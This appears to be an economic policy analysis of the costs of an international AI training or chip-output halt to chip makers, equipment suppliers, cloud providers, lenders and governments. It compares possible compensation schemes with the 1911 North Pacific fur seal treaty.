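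Lower prices would attract some buyers, but deep cuts could lose TSMC more money than leaving capacity idle. Under the cost assumption above, idling a third of its HPC capacity would lose it $10.6 billion of revenue and save $1.1 billion in materials and other costs, for a net loss of $9.5 billion. If TSMC offered that capacity to phone makers at a discount, they would want the same discount on the $9.8 billion they already spend. Even if the discount filled every line, a discount of more than 47 percent would lose TSMC more than idling the capacity. If its remaining HPC customers also demanded the lower price, that threshold would fall to 23 percent.

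Memory makers keep producing while prices fall because their products are nearly interchangeable, and competitors would take the sales of any firm that held back supply. TSMC has no rival of similar size in advanced chips, so it can leave machines idle. Korea would therefore lose mainly profit, while Taiwan would lose more of its production.

Cheaper memory would help TSMC. In October the company said it was planning cautiously for 2027 because expensive components were hurting sales of consumer products. If a halt made memory cheap again, people would buy more phones and computers, and TSMC would sell more of the processors inside them. Some of the money Korea lost would reach Taiwan this way without any government arranging it.

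Advanced packaging capacity is harder to reuse. TSMC mounts an AI chip's processors and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a shared base with fine wiring. Its largest packages now in production cover about five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and it is developing versions that cover nine and fourteen times that exposure area. Phones don't need packages this large. Server CPUs and network chips could use some of the capacity, but TSMC built so much of it because of AI demand.

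Packaging is now so scarce that it limits the growth of TSMC's customers, according to Wei, but a strict output cap would quickly create a surplus. Advanced packaging made up just over 10 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and the company expected a low-teens percentage in 2026, or somewhere over $20 billion, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Packaging, testing, mask making and some smaller items take 10 to 20 percent of this year's investment budget, or between $6 billion and $13 billion. A fund limited to equipment with no other use could start with packaging, and the bill would be far below TSMC's total loss of sales.

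### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan think the chip industry helps protect them from China, which claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, and Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase in a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. An invasion or a blockade would cut off chips that the world needs. The loss would hurt China, which gives it a reason not to attack, and would hurt the United States enough to give it a reason to intervene.

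If this is right, an AI halt would reduce Taiwan's security as well as its income. American technology companies now depend on TSMC for their largest investments. After a halt they would need fewer of its chips, and an American president might take fewer risks to protect the supply. Annual payments couldn't make up for this, because a government that expects an invasion to end its existence won't accept a higher chance of one in return for money.

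There are good reasons to doubt that the shield is so strong. The United States had a defence treaty with Taiwan from 1955 until 1980 and sent warships during the crises of the 1950s, all before TSMC existed. The United States still has strategic reasons to care who controls the island, such as control of the sea routes around it. China's claim is political, and its leaders might accept great economic damage to enforce it. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded. They thought the plants alone did too little to deter an attack, and that China might hope to capture them.

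Taiwan's "silicon shield" is changing even without a halt, because each advanced plant that TSMC opens in Arizona makes the United States a little less dependent on the island. In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs, arguing that this would leave the United States better able to defend Taiwan. Taiwan's government rejected the idea. A halt that slowed construction in Arizona would keep a larger share of the remaining production in Taiwan.

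Taiwan would also remain important for other chips. In early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, American, German and Japanese officials asked Taiwan for help because their carmakers had run out of chips. A halt might weaken one motive for China to attack Taiwan. If China believed that American AI would soon give the United States a decisive military advantage, it would have a reason to cut off the supply of AI chips first.

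A halt might make Taiwan more or less safe, and nobody can reliably price the difference. The most useful compensation would probably be military. American law commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive weapons but doesn't oblige American forces to fight. A firmer promise of defense could directly address the fear that a halt would leave Taiwan less safe, but China would have to join any halt and would be very unlikely to sign an agreement containing that promise.

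### Joining a treaty without being a recognised state

Taiwan would also have trouble signing a treaty. The United Nations has recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative since 1971, and only about a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with Taipei. China would object to any treaty that listed Taiwan as a state, and Taiwan would object to one that China signed on its behalf.

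Governments have found ways around this problem before. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and takes part in some fisheries commissions as a "fishing entity". In the closest precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a 1971 agreement with Taiwan and the United States, although Taiwan is not a member. Inspectors could monitor chip plants under a similar arrangement.

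A fund could pay Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan, a nonprofit that serves as an unofficial US embassy, and its Taiwanese counterpart. The two have long signed agreements with each other. The fund could also pay TSMC directly, but the money would then go to the company's shareholders, most of whom are foreign. The Taiwanese government and the workers who lost their jobs would get little of it.

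The MIRI draft's rule on chip-making machines would be hard for Taiwan to accept. Since each transfer would need the consent of both the United States and China, China could block TSMC's purchases of new machines from ASML. If the treaty treated Taiwan as an outsider, the presumption of denial would make its position even worse. The drafters could solve this by guaranteeing replacement machines for plants under inspection. Taiwan would probably want that guarantee before it discussed money.

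### Why equipment orders fall furthest

A chip maker earns money from all the capacity it has, but it buys machines only to add capacity or to replace worn-out tools. Sales of equipment therefore depend on how fast the industry grows. If K is the existing capacity, g its annual growth and r the share that needs replacing each year, demand for equipment is

(g + r) × K

If capacity grows by 15 percent a year and 5 percent needs replacing, chip makers buy machines equal to 20 percent of capacity. If growth stops, they buy only the 5 percent. Equipment sales fall by three-quarters, although the plants make as many chips as before.

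| Annual growth of chip capacity | Equipment bought, as a share of capacity | Change in equipment sales |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | – |
| 10% | 15% | −25% |
| 5% | 10% | −50% |
| 0% | 5% | −75% |

Equipment makers would lose sales even under slow joint scaling. If a cap on computing power reduced the growth of chip capacity from 15 to 10 percent, TSMC would still sell more chips every year, but its equipment suppliers would lose a quarter of their sales. A fund that paid only countries whose chip output fell would give these suppliers nothing.

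The actual fall in equipment purchases could be larger or smaller than in the table. Chip makers can use machines from idle plants in busy ones, as TSMC's conversion of 5-nanometre tools shows, and might then buy almost nothing for several years. But they also buy machines to make better chips. If these upgrades came to another 5 percent of capacity each year and continued after the halt, total purchases would fall from 25 to 10 percent of capacity, or by 60 percent. Growth in chips for other uses would also continue during an AI halt.

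张 reports that analysts on average expect TSMC to invest $75 billion in 2027, while Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. If a halt cut that investment to $20 billion, equipment makers and builders would together lose $55 billion to $70 billion from this one customer that year, depending on which forecast is the baseline.

The equipment makers would also lose revenue early, because TSMC can stop ordering machines for a new plant on the day a treaty is signed, while its existing plants continue to make chips for months. TSMC pays for its machines out of later chip sales, so a fund that replaced all of those sales and also ASML's lost orders would pay for the same machines twice. To avoid this, the fund should subtract what TSMC saves on machines from what TSMC loses on chips.

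### ASML and its Japanese counterparts

ASML sold €32.7 billion of machines and services in 2025, according to its annual results, and ended the year with €38.8 billion of undelivered orders, equal to about 14 months of sales. That backlog would give the company some time to adjust to a halt, but only if customers still wanted the machines and governments still allowed delivery. In July 2026, an analyst on TSMC's call said that ASML had just announced an expansion of its capacity to make extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2028.

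ASML earns roughly a quarter of its revenue from servicing and upgrading machines already in use, which plants still need as long as they keep running. If sales of new machines fell by three-quarters and service income held steady, total revenue would fall by about 56 percent. ASML can't report precisely how much of its revenue comes from AI, because the same machine can print an AI processor one week and a phone processor the next.

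Japan's largest equipment maker is Tokyo Electron, whose machines coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, deposit thin films and etch them. It sold ¥2.43 trillion of equipment and services in the year to March 2025. Advantest makes machines that test finished chips, and its sales were ¥780 billion. Screen, which specialises in cleaning wafers, sold ¥625 billion. Disco, whose machines grind wafers thin and cut them up, sold ¥393 billion. These results predate much of the 2026 investment boom, so current sales are probably higher.

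Advantest and Disco probably depend on AI the most. Advantest makes testers, and AI processors take a long time to test because they are large and complicated. Disco makes the grinders that HBM makers use to thin memory chips before stacking them. Under an output cap, customers would have plenty of idle testers and grinders and little reason to buy more. Tokyo Electron and Screen sell to almost every kind of chip plant, so their sales would fall less if demand for other chips kept growing.

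All these companies also sell to China, where export controls have already reduced their sales. A halt would hit them harder if China had built up its own equipment industry by then, because they could not replace lost AI orders with Chinese ones.

### Which government would feel it most

The table compares each group's annual sales with the size of its home economy. The shares are rough, and they overstate each company's contribution to GDP because sales include the value of materials bought from others.

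| Economy | Companies | Annual sales | Sales as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC | $176 billion (2026) | about 17% |
| Netherlands | ASML | €32.7 billion (2025) | about 3% |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Screen, Disco | ¥4.2 trillion (year to March 2025) | about 0.7% |

Taiwan would lose the most relative to GDP, even though the equipment makers would lose a larger share of their sales than TSMC. If TSMC lost a third of its HPC orders and found no other buyers, the lost sales would equal about 4 percent of Taiwan's GDP, not counting losses at server assemblers. A 56 percent fall in ASML's revenue would equal about 1.6 percent of Dutch GDP. If the Japanese equipment makers' sales had doubled since March 2025 and then fell by three-quarters, the loss would equal about 1 percent of Japan's GDP.

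Part of the Dutch loss would fall on other countries. Zeiss, in Germany, makes the mirrors in ASML's most advanced machines, and ASML builds their light sources in California. Most of the rest would fall on the region around Eindhoven. In 2024 the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training there, partly because it feared that ASML would expand abroad. Dutch politicians may therefore ask for more than the national figures would justify.

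Japan takes part in many layers of the AI supply chain but supplies only a few elements in each, according to Liu and Turobov. Its losses would be spread over many companies, few of which could pressure their government as ASML or TSMC could. TSMC is also expanding in Japan, where a 3-nanometre plant is due to start production in 2028. Japan would lose the plant's jobs if TSMC cancelled it.

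## Cloud providers and the debt behind data centres

Cloud providers buy most of the AI chips that depend on Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. An AI halt would cost them some of the rent that AI developers pay, but they could also stop spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on new data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could probably survive the lost rent easily, but providers that borrowed to build data centres for one or two customers might not. Some of those providers' lenders are in countries that make no chips.

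### What OpenAI and Anthropic owe

AI developers usually rent computing power under multi-year contracts. The largest cloud providers also sell access to finished models and own shares in the developers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39 percent from a year earlier, and an operating profit of $17.8 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Microsoft's Azure brought in $33.2 billion, up 48 percent, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Oracle is smaller, with $19.2 billion of revenue from all its businesses in the quarter to May (Aesop Academy, 2026).

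OpenAI provided $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the latest quarter, about 11 percent of the total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's unpaid bills to Microsoft rose from $6 billion in June to $7.2 billion in September.

A provider's backlog is revenue that customers have promised by contract but the provider hasn't yet earned. The four largest American providers had a combined backlog of $2.33 trillion by August, according to *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (Evans, 2026). The Information reported in May that contracts involving OpenAI and Anthropic made up over half of the backlog, which was then about $2 trillion (quoted in Parekh, *Anthropic & OpenAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*).

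The backlogs in the table come from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, Aesop Academy, Evans, and Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), which also gives Anthropic's minimum payments. Microsoft's OpenAI figure comes from The Next Platform's *Microsoft Is More Dependent On OpenAI Than The Converse* (2026), and Oracle's comes from 2025 press reports.

| Provider | Backlog | Known commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic |
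|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion (September 2026) | OpenAI $281 billion (end of 2025), Anthropic at least $45 billion |
| Oracle | $638 billion (May 2026) | OpenAI about $300 billion |
| Amazon | $578 billion (September 2026) | Anthropic at least $110 billion |
| Google | $462 billion (March 2026) | Anthropic at least $121 billion |

The last column is incomplete, since OpenAI also rents from other providers, such as Amazon. OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog was 45 percent at the end of 2025. If OpenAI signed no further contracts with Microsoft after that, its share had fallen to 42 percent or less by September.

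Specialist providers are smaller and rent out little besides AI chips. CoreWeave had a backlog of $132.5 billion at the end of September, of which customers had paid $10.0 billion in advance (Sean, 2026, *Revenue Backlog vs RPO*). Its largest customer provided 30 percent of its revenue in the third quarter. For Nebius, a Dutch company, the figure was 33 percent (Sean, 2026, *Customer Concentration, Explained*). Microsoft rents some of its capacity from other providers, so one chip can appear in two backlogs, and a compensation fund should count it only once.

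### How firm the contracts are

Anthropic's compute commitments reached $900.9 billion in November, more than either total reported when it first filed to go public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft the minimums in their contracts even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can leave those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them, though it can also cancel any Microsoft capacity that never arrives. Its contracts with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, are much less binding, because from early 2027 either side can end them on 90 days' notice.

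A training cap that left the chips running would give Anthropic no obvious way to avoid its minimum payments. But a halt that forced providers to switch chips off could make the provider the party that failed to deliver. Providers therefore have a strong interest in verification, because if inspectors can tell inference from training, the chips can stay on and providers can still demand those payments.

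Even a firm contract protects a cloud provider only if the customer can pay. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year. Its spending commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If a halt froze its revenue at the current level, the shortfall would use up its $132 billion of cash and short-term investments in under three years, even if it had no other costs. The cash would last longer if Anthropic cancelled its SpaceXAI contract or if sales of existing models kept growing, as they might. But Anthropic's own customers can leave whenever they like (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Google and Amazon would probably renegotiate before they let such a large customer go bankrupt.

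### What a training cap would remove and what it would leave

A training cap would end demand for clusters that train the next generation of models, and developers would drop many of the sites they had planned for them. Cancelling a site early is fairly cheap. Chips are by far the most expensive part of a data centre and usually arrive at the end of construction, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). A company that stopped halfway would lose the building work and perhaps a deposit for power equipment.

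A temporary halt would cost even less. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and estimate that a year's delay reduces its lifetime value by about 5.5 percent. They assume that demand will still be there a year later, which investors might doubt once a government has halted the industry.

Inference would continue, and the big providers expect it to grow quickly. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, thinks Bedrock, a service that runs models from several developers, could become as large as Amazon's core computing service. Customers have already booked AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027, according to *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026). Some of these bookings are for training, but other customers must be waiting for capacity that a cap would free.

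A cap would idle a quarter to a third of the world's AI chips, by the rough estimate above. If 30 percent fell idle and the remaining demand grew by 20 percent a year, customers would be using the idle chips again in about two years. Until then, the surplus would lower the price of renting chips.

### Chips that last eight years instead of four

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected working life, which is called depreciation. Operators replace AI chips and servers every three to six years, partly because newer chips do more work with the same electricity and partly because newer models need more memory and speed. If the models stopped changing, old chips could stay useful for longer.

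Suppose a provider buys $40 billion of chips. Without a halt, the chips earn $16 billion a year in rent, cost $2 billion a year to run and become obsolete after four years. Under a training cap, the rent falls by a third, but the chips take eight years to become obsolete.

| Annual figures | No halt, four years | Training cap, eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $16.0 billion | $10.7 billion |
| Running costs | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
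| Depreciation | $10.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Profit | $4.0 billion | $3.7 billion |

With a halt, annual profit falls by only 8 percent. If the rent fell by the same third but the chips still lasted only four years, the provider would lose $1.3 billion a year. Discounting at 10 percent a year gives a similar result, with income after running costs worth $44 billion without a halt and $46 billion with one.

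Eight years may be too optimistic, because some chips wear out and a training cap wouldn't stop Nvidia from selling more efficient ones, which would lower the rent on older chips. But electricity usually costs less than 10 percent of an AI data centre's revenue, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so an owner with enough space and power would keep old chips running even at a much lower rent.

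An output cap would help the owners much more. With few new chips for sale, existing ones would become scarce as inference grew, and cloud providers could charge more to rent them out. The same cap would cost Nvidia, TSMC and SK Hynix most of their AI sales. Compensating cloud providers from a fund would then be odd, and there is a good argument that they should pay into it.

But the provider's lenders may not be willing to wait eight years. Suppose the provider in the example borrowed $32 billion at 8 percent interest, repayable in four equal annual instalments of $9.7 billion. Without a halt, it has $14 billion a year to make these payments. Under the cap it has $8.7 billion, so unless it has other money it defaults in the first year, even though its chips will earn more in total than they would have without a halt. Spreading the loan over eight years would cut the annual payment to $5.6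 billion. For a provider in this position, a government guarantee that persuaded lenders to wait would cost taxpayers much less than a grant.

### Borrowing that assumes growth

The largest providers can no longer fund their data centres entirely from profits, as they used to. Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Over the year to September, it spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in. Alphabet, Google's parent, bought over $51 billion of property and equipment in the third quarter alone. Amazon could close its shortfall by cutting investment by about a fifth, so a halt probably wouldn't endanger it.

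Oracle has less financial room to absorb lost revenue. It expects a net capital outlay of about $70 billion in the year to May 2027, more than its revenue in the previous year, and plans to raise about $40 billion of that by borrowing and issuing shares. Many of its AI customers pay for chips in advance or bring their own, which moves part of the risk to them.

The Bank of England has warned in its financial stability reports that borrowing for AI could spread losses to lenders if the industry's share prices fell sharply. It is concerned partly because AI companies are increasingly tied to one another.

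Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent it chips and have agreed to provide up to $35 billion of further financing. Zinner reports that Amazon's part becomes available as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity, while Google's depends partly on Anthropic's revenue. A halt could make Anthropic miss both kinds of target and lose access to the money when it most needed it.

Other debt does not appear in the developers' accounts. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported deal of about $36 billion in which a company created for the purpose would borrow money to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google make the chips, would protect lenders holding the safer debt against part of any fall in the chips' value. As of June, nobody had confirmed that the deal had closed.

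The reported terms include $31 billion of safer notes and $4.5 billion of riskier ones. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for $25 billion, the riskier lenders would lose everything and the safer ones would be $6 billion short before Broadcom's help. The chips' longer working life would be little help to a lender who had to sell in the first month. If many borrowers defaulted together, their lenders would all try to sell chips at once, and the lower price would reduce the security behind other loans backed by chips.

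### Losses for lenders far from the chip industry

The companies that arrange such deals raise money from insurers, pension funds and banks around the world. In 2007 the German bank IKB needed a rescue because it had backed investments in American mortgages, even though few of its own customers had any connection to American housing. AI debt could spread losses in a similar way. A pension fund in Canada or an insurer in Britain might own part of a loan on a data centre in Texas, and that holding would not appear in either country's trade statistics.

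Shareholders are also exposed. Norway makes no AI chips, but its sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, so any large fall in American technology stocks reduces its national savings.

Investors already react sharply to news about a single developer. On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $50 billion, while many investors had believed it was about $70 billion. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell by 8 percent during the day and Oracle's by 6 percent. OpenAI hadn't lost any customers, and the difference came mostly from how investors had counted sales through cloud partners. They would probably react more strongly to a treaty that stopped OpenAI's training.

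Lenders have a weaker claim to compensation than Korean or Taiwanese chip workers because they charged interest for taking a risk and could have spread their money more widely. Central banks also have tools for a financial panic, such as emergency loans to sound banks. But a finance ministry that feared a banking crisis might refuse to sign a halt, even if its country exported nothing to the AI industry. The coalition would do well to arrange emergency lending before announcing the halt.

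### The United States would both pay and lose

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025. The largest owners of Nvidia's chips are Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026). The United States is therefore the country most likely to pay for a compensation fund, but its companies would also lose a great deal.

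America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters this year, about 2 percent of American GDP. Much of this money goes to foreign suppliers, so GDP would fall by less than 2 percent if the spending stopped. If a halt cut the spending in half, the companies would keep $335 billion a year, much of which would otherwise have gone to SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC.

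In principle, the buyers' savings could cover much of the suppliers' losses. But those savings would belong to the shareholders of Amazon and Microsoft, and Congress would have to tax them before it could send the money to South Korea or Taiwan. Many voters would object. Builders and electricians would have lost work on cancelled data centres, retirement accounts would be smaller, and Nvidia would be earning less. American politicians would be under pressure to help Americans who had lost out first.

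The United States has little to gain from staying out of the agreement, because it hosts most of the world's AI computing and a halt without it would achieve little. In the earlier inequality, its B_out is close to zero, so it should be willing to join without a side payment if it takes the danger seriously. Other governments know this and will expect it to contribute. American negotiators can answer that their country is already bearing a large loss.

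Some of the money could come from rich countries with little AI infrastructure. The European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. Germany, France and Italy would get the same safety as everyone else while giving up far less income, relative to their size, than Taiwan or the Netherlands.

### Data centres in allied and Gulf states

Most American allies would mostly lose planned data centres rather than existing income. As of June 2026, Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly reported major AI data centres in operation, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Australia and France have projects of about a gigawatt, ten times the size of the American site in the Carnegie model. The EU plans to support large computing clusters, which it calls "AI gigafactories", but construction had not begun by June. A halt could let these governments redesign the sites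 for inference before buying many chips.

Private companies could fare worse. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the British provider Nscale holds commitments equal to 3,133 times its annual revenue. If its customers withdrew, Nscale would lose nearly all of its expected business, but the effect on the British economy would be small because so little of that business exists yet.

The United Arab Emirates has more at stake. It ranks first of the ten countries in the Carnegie model, mainly because a large data centre takes about 22 months to build there, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. OpenAI's Stargate project includes a site in the country. At the prices Phillips-Robins and colleagues use, 100 megawatts of new chips bring in nearly $200 million a month, so a gigawatt would bring in up to $24 billion a year. But because most of the equipment is imported and a finished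 data centre employs few people, the Emirates would mainly lose the profit on their investment and the influence they hope to gain as a centre for AI.

The war with Iran makes it hard to say how much of their planned data centre capacity the Emirates would have built without a halt. Iran's military has publicly threatened the Stargate site, and by one estimate the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold. If a long war delayed construction by a year and raised other costs, the Emirates would fall from first to sixth place in the model. A payment based on the announced plans could compensate them for data centres they would never have finished.

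The Gulf states could also demand money to join an agreement, because outside it their cheap energy, plentiful capital and fast construction would attract developers who wanted to keep training. But the Gulf states would need American or Chinese chips, which members would normally refuse to sell to outsiders under MIRI's draft. The Emirates would then have only the chips they already owned, which would soon be inadequate for a large new training run. Reliable access to chips for inference might persuade them to join at a lower cost than cash.

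## The 1911 fur seal treaty: sharing income from a permitted harvest

Governments have compensated each other in goods instead of cash before. In 1911 Japan and Britain, which still handled Canada's foreign policy, agreed to stop their subjects from hunting fur seals at sea. In return, the United States and Russia gave Japan and Canada a share of the sealskins from their own harvest on land, which remained legal. Some proposals would fund an AI halt in much the same way, using revenue from permitted AI.

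### Hunting on land and hunting at sea

Northern fur seals live mostly in the open Pacific but come ashore each summer to breed. About four-fifths of them breed on the Pribilof Islands in the Bering Sea, which the United States bought with Alaska in 1867. In 1911 most of the others bred on Russia's Commander Islands and Japan's Robben Island. One male mates with about 30 females, so hunters on land could pick out young males and kill most of them without reducing births. In most years from 1871 to 1889, a company that leased the Pribilofs from the American government took about 100,000 skins.

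Hunters on ships couldn't tell males from females in the water. Females supplied 50 to 85 percent of the skins they took, according to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The Fur Seals Convention* (1912). Most of these females were pregnant, and many also had a pup on shore that then starved. Other seals sank before the hunters could reach them. The sea catch from the Pribilof herd rose from about 10,000 a year in the early 1880s to nearly 62,000 in 1894, then fell as the seals became scarce. By 1910 the herd had shrunk to fewer than 150,000 animals, according to Riley's *Fur Seal Industry of the Pribilof Islands, 1786-1965* (1967). Biologists later estimated that it had numbered about a million in the 1870s.

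The United States first tried force, seizing Canadian sealing ships in the Bering Sea from 1886. Britain objected, and in 1893 a tribunal in Paris ruled that the United States had no authority over seals more than three miles from shore. The tribunal did require American and British ships to stop hunting from May to July, stay 60 miles from the Pribilofs and use only spears in the Bering Sea. These rules failed within months because seals usually swam three times that distance to feed, and skilled spearmen turned out to be deadlier than men with shotguns.

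The rules also didn't apply to Japan. In 1897 the United States banned its own citizens from hunting at sea and drew up a *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter* with Russia and Japan, but Britain did not join. By 1911 Canada had no ships known to be hunting seals, while Japan had at least 30, which took about 12,700 skins. Each limit on American and Canadian hunters had caused leakage by leaving more seals for the Japanese.

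### What the four governments agreed

*The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911) banned all sealing at sea in the Pacific north of 30° latitude, except by indigenous people who hunted from small canoes without firearms. A naval officer from any member could seize a ship that broke the ban, but had to hand it over to the ship's own country for trial. Members also had to close their ports to sealing ships.

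Each year the United States had to deliver 15 percent of the Pribilof skins to Canada and 15 percent to Japan. Russia owed them the same shares of its own harvest. Japan, which also had a breeding island, owed 10 percent each to the United States, Canada and Russia. The percentages applied to both the number and the value of the skins, so a government couldn't keep the best ones for itself. Each share came out of the gross harvest, and the island's owner paid all the costs. In 1910 the United States sold its skins for $404,000 and spent about $101,000 on running the islands. A 15 percent share of the sales would have been 20 percent of the income left after costs.

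Since the herd would take years to recover, the United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the treaty took effect. This was an advance, which the United States could recoup by keeping skins from their later shares. The United States guaranteed each country at least 1,000 skins a year. If it stopped the harvest altogether, it owed each country $10,000 a year instead, which it could later recoup in skins with 4 percent interest. If the herd fell below 100,000 seals, the United States could stop the harvest and pay nothing.

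Members also agreed to bar imports of skins from these herds unless they carried an official mark showing that a government had taken them on land. The main auctions were in London, so British membership closed the best market to illegal skins. An owner who registered a ship in a country outside the treaty could still hunt, but would struggle to sell the catch.

The treaty ran for 15 years, and after that any member could end it with a year's notice.

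### Japan's share of one year's harvest

The United States received about $30 a skin in 1910. The table uses this price to compare Japan's sea catch in 1911 with its 15 percent share of the Pribilof harvest in three different years. It leaves out Japan's share of the Russian harvest. The land harvest figures come from Riley.

| | Skins for Japan | Value at $30 each | Who paid for the hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
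| Sea catch, 1911 | 12,700 | $381,000 | Japanese ship owners |
| 15% of the 1911 land harvest (12,006) | 1,801 | $54,000 | United States |
| 15% of the 1918 land harvest (34,890) | 5,234 | $157,000 | United States |
| 15% of the 1939 land harvest (60,473) | 9,071 | $272,000 | United States |

Japan gave up $381,000 of sales for skins worth $54,000, but the ship owners had to pay for ships, crews and supplies out of those sales. If they kept less than 14 percent of their sales as profit, Japan as a whole was better off with the skins even in the first year. The $200,000 advance added nearly four years' worth of shares at the 1911 rate.

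The sea catch was also shrinking. It had fallen by about 9 percent a year since 1894, and at that rate Japan's ships would have taken about 97,000 more skins by the end of 1926. Japan's share of the actual Pribilof harvest over those 15 years came to about 37,000 skins, at no cost. To do better outside the treaty, the ship owners would have had to keep more than 38 percent of their sales as profit. That is unlikely in a hunt open to anyone with a ship, because such high profits would attract more ships until the profits disappeared.

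Canada had no sealing fleet left to lose, so any skins it received were a gain. It received as much as Japan because its ships had a legal right to resume sealing once the herd recovered, and the United States needed Britain to give up that right. A fund for an AI halt could face similar claims from states that earn little from AI now but could earn more if others stopped.

The United States did less well at first than one might expect. Its 70 percent share of the Pribilof skins averaged about 11,500 a year up to 1926, slightly fewer than it had taken in 1911. But its harvest had almost halved in the ten years before the treaty and would probably have kept falling without the treaty. By 1939 its share had grown to about 42,000 skins a year.

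Japanese ships did nearly all the sea hunting by 1911, so there was no point in a treaty without Japan. Japan therefore had little prospect of doing even better by staying out while the others stopped hunting and the herd recovered. In the earlier inequality, its B_out was close to zero.

*International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, by the economist Scott Barrett, describes redistributing the skins as one of five parts of the treaty's "recipe for success". The treaty also banned sealing at sea, enforced participation, enforced compliance and deterred entry. *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, a chapter from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that draws on Barrett's work, explains why the total income grew. Under open access, no hunter had a reason to leave a seal for next year, because someone else would take it. The ban on sealing at sea left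 each herd with a single owner on land, who had a reason to leave some seals for later years.

### Recovery, payments and Japan's exit

In August 1912, eight months after the treaty took effect, Congress suspended the commercial harvest on the Pribilofs for five years. Some campaigners said that killing seals on land had contributed to the herd's decline. The zoologist Frederic Lucas had warned the House committee that a suspension would look like an attempt to evade America's obligations to Japan and Canada. During the suspension, islanders still killed a few thousand seals a year for food, but under the treaty the United States owed each partner only $10,000 a year, less than a fifth of the value of a 15 percent share in 1911.

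Japan and Canada had little protection against this. In the last ten years of the initial term, Russia and Japan had to kill at least 5 percent of their seals each year, within limits, so that there would be skins to share. The United States did not accept this duty. An AI fund financed by a share of income would have the same weakness if the states paying into it could also decide how much AI to permit.

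The harvest recovered quickly after the suspension. In 1912 the Bureau of Fisheries forecast that the United States could take 262,000 skins over the 15 years, assuming an uninterrupted harvest. The actual total was about 247,000, only 6 percent less. *Fur-Seal Skin Sales*, an undated American government account of sales since 1910, puts the payments to Britain and Japan at $505,434.64 each. The herd grew to about 1.5 million by the mid-1960s.

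The money went to governments, and they didn't have to pass it on. In *The Fur Seals of Early American Alaska*, the historian Amanda Shirnina writes that Japanese and Canadian hunters "did not feel lucky to have their livelihoods taken away", while their governments were pleased. In 1913 Canada appointed the Royal Commission on Claims by Pelagic Sealers to decide how to divide its compensation among the sealers. Most of the claims it received were for losses from the 1893 rules, which had taken effect 20 years earlier, according to the archive's description of the commission's *Commission to Investigate into and Report upon Claims*.

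Japan gave notice on October 23, 1940, according to the UK Parliament's *Convention between the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, and Russia* (1911), and the treaty ended a year later. Japan's share of the Pribilof harvest was then worth about five times as many skins as in 1911, so the payments had not stopped. But the larger herd also made hunting at sea more tempting. The House committee had warned in 1912 that members would leave after 15 years if their shares were worth less than the profits from sea hunting. Shirnina points instead to Japan's heavy dependence on the sea. Relations with the United States were also collapsing, and the two countries were at war by the end of 1941, so it is hard to say how much the seals influenced Japan's decision.

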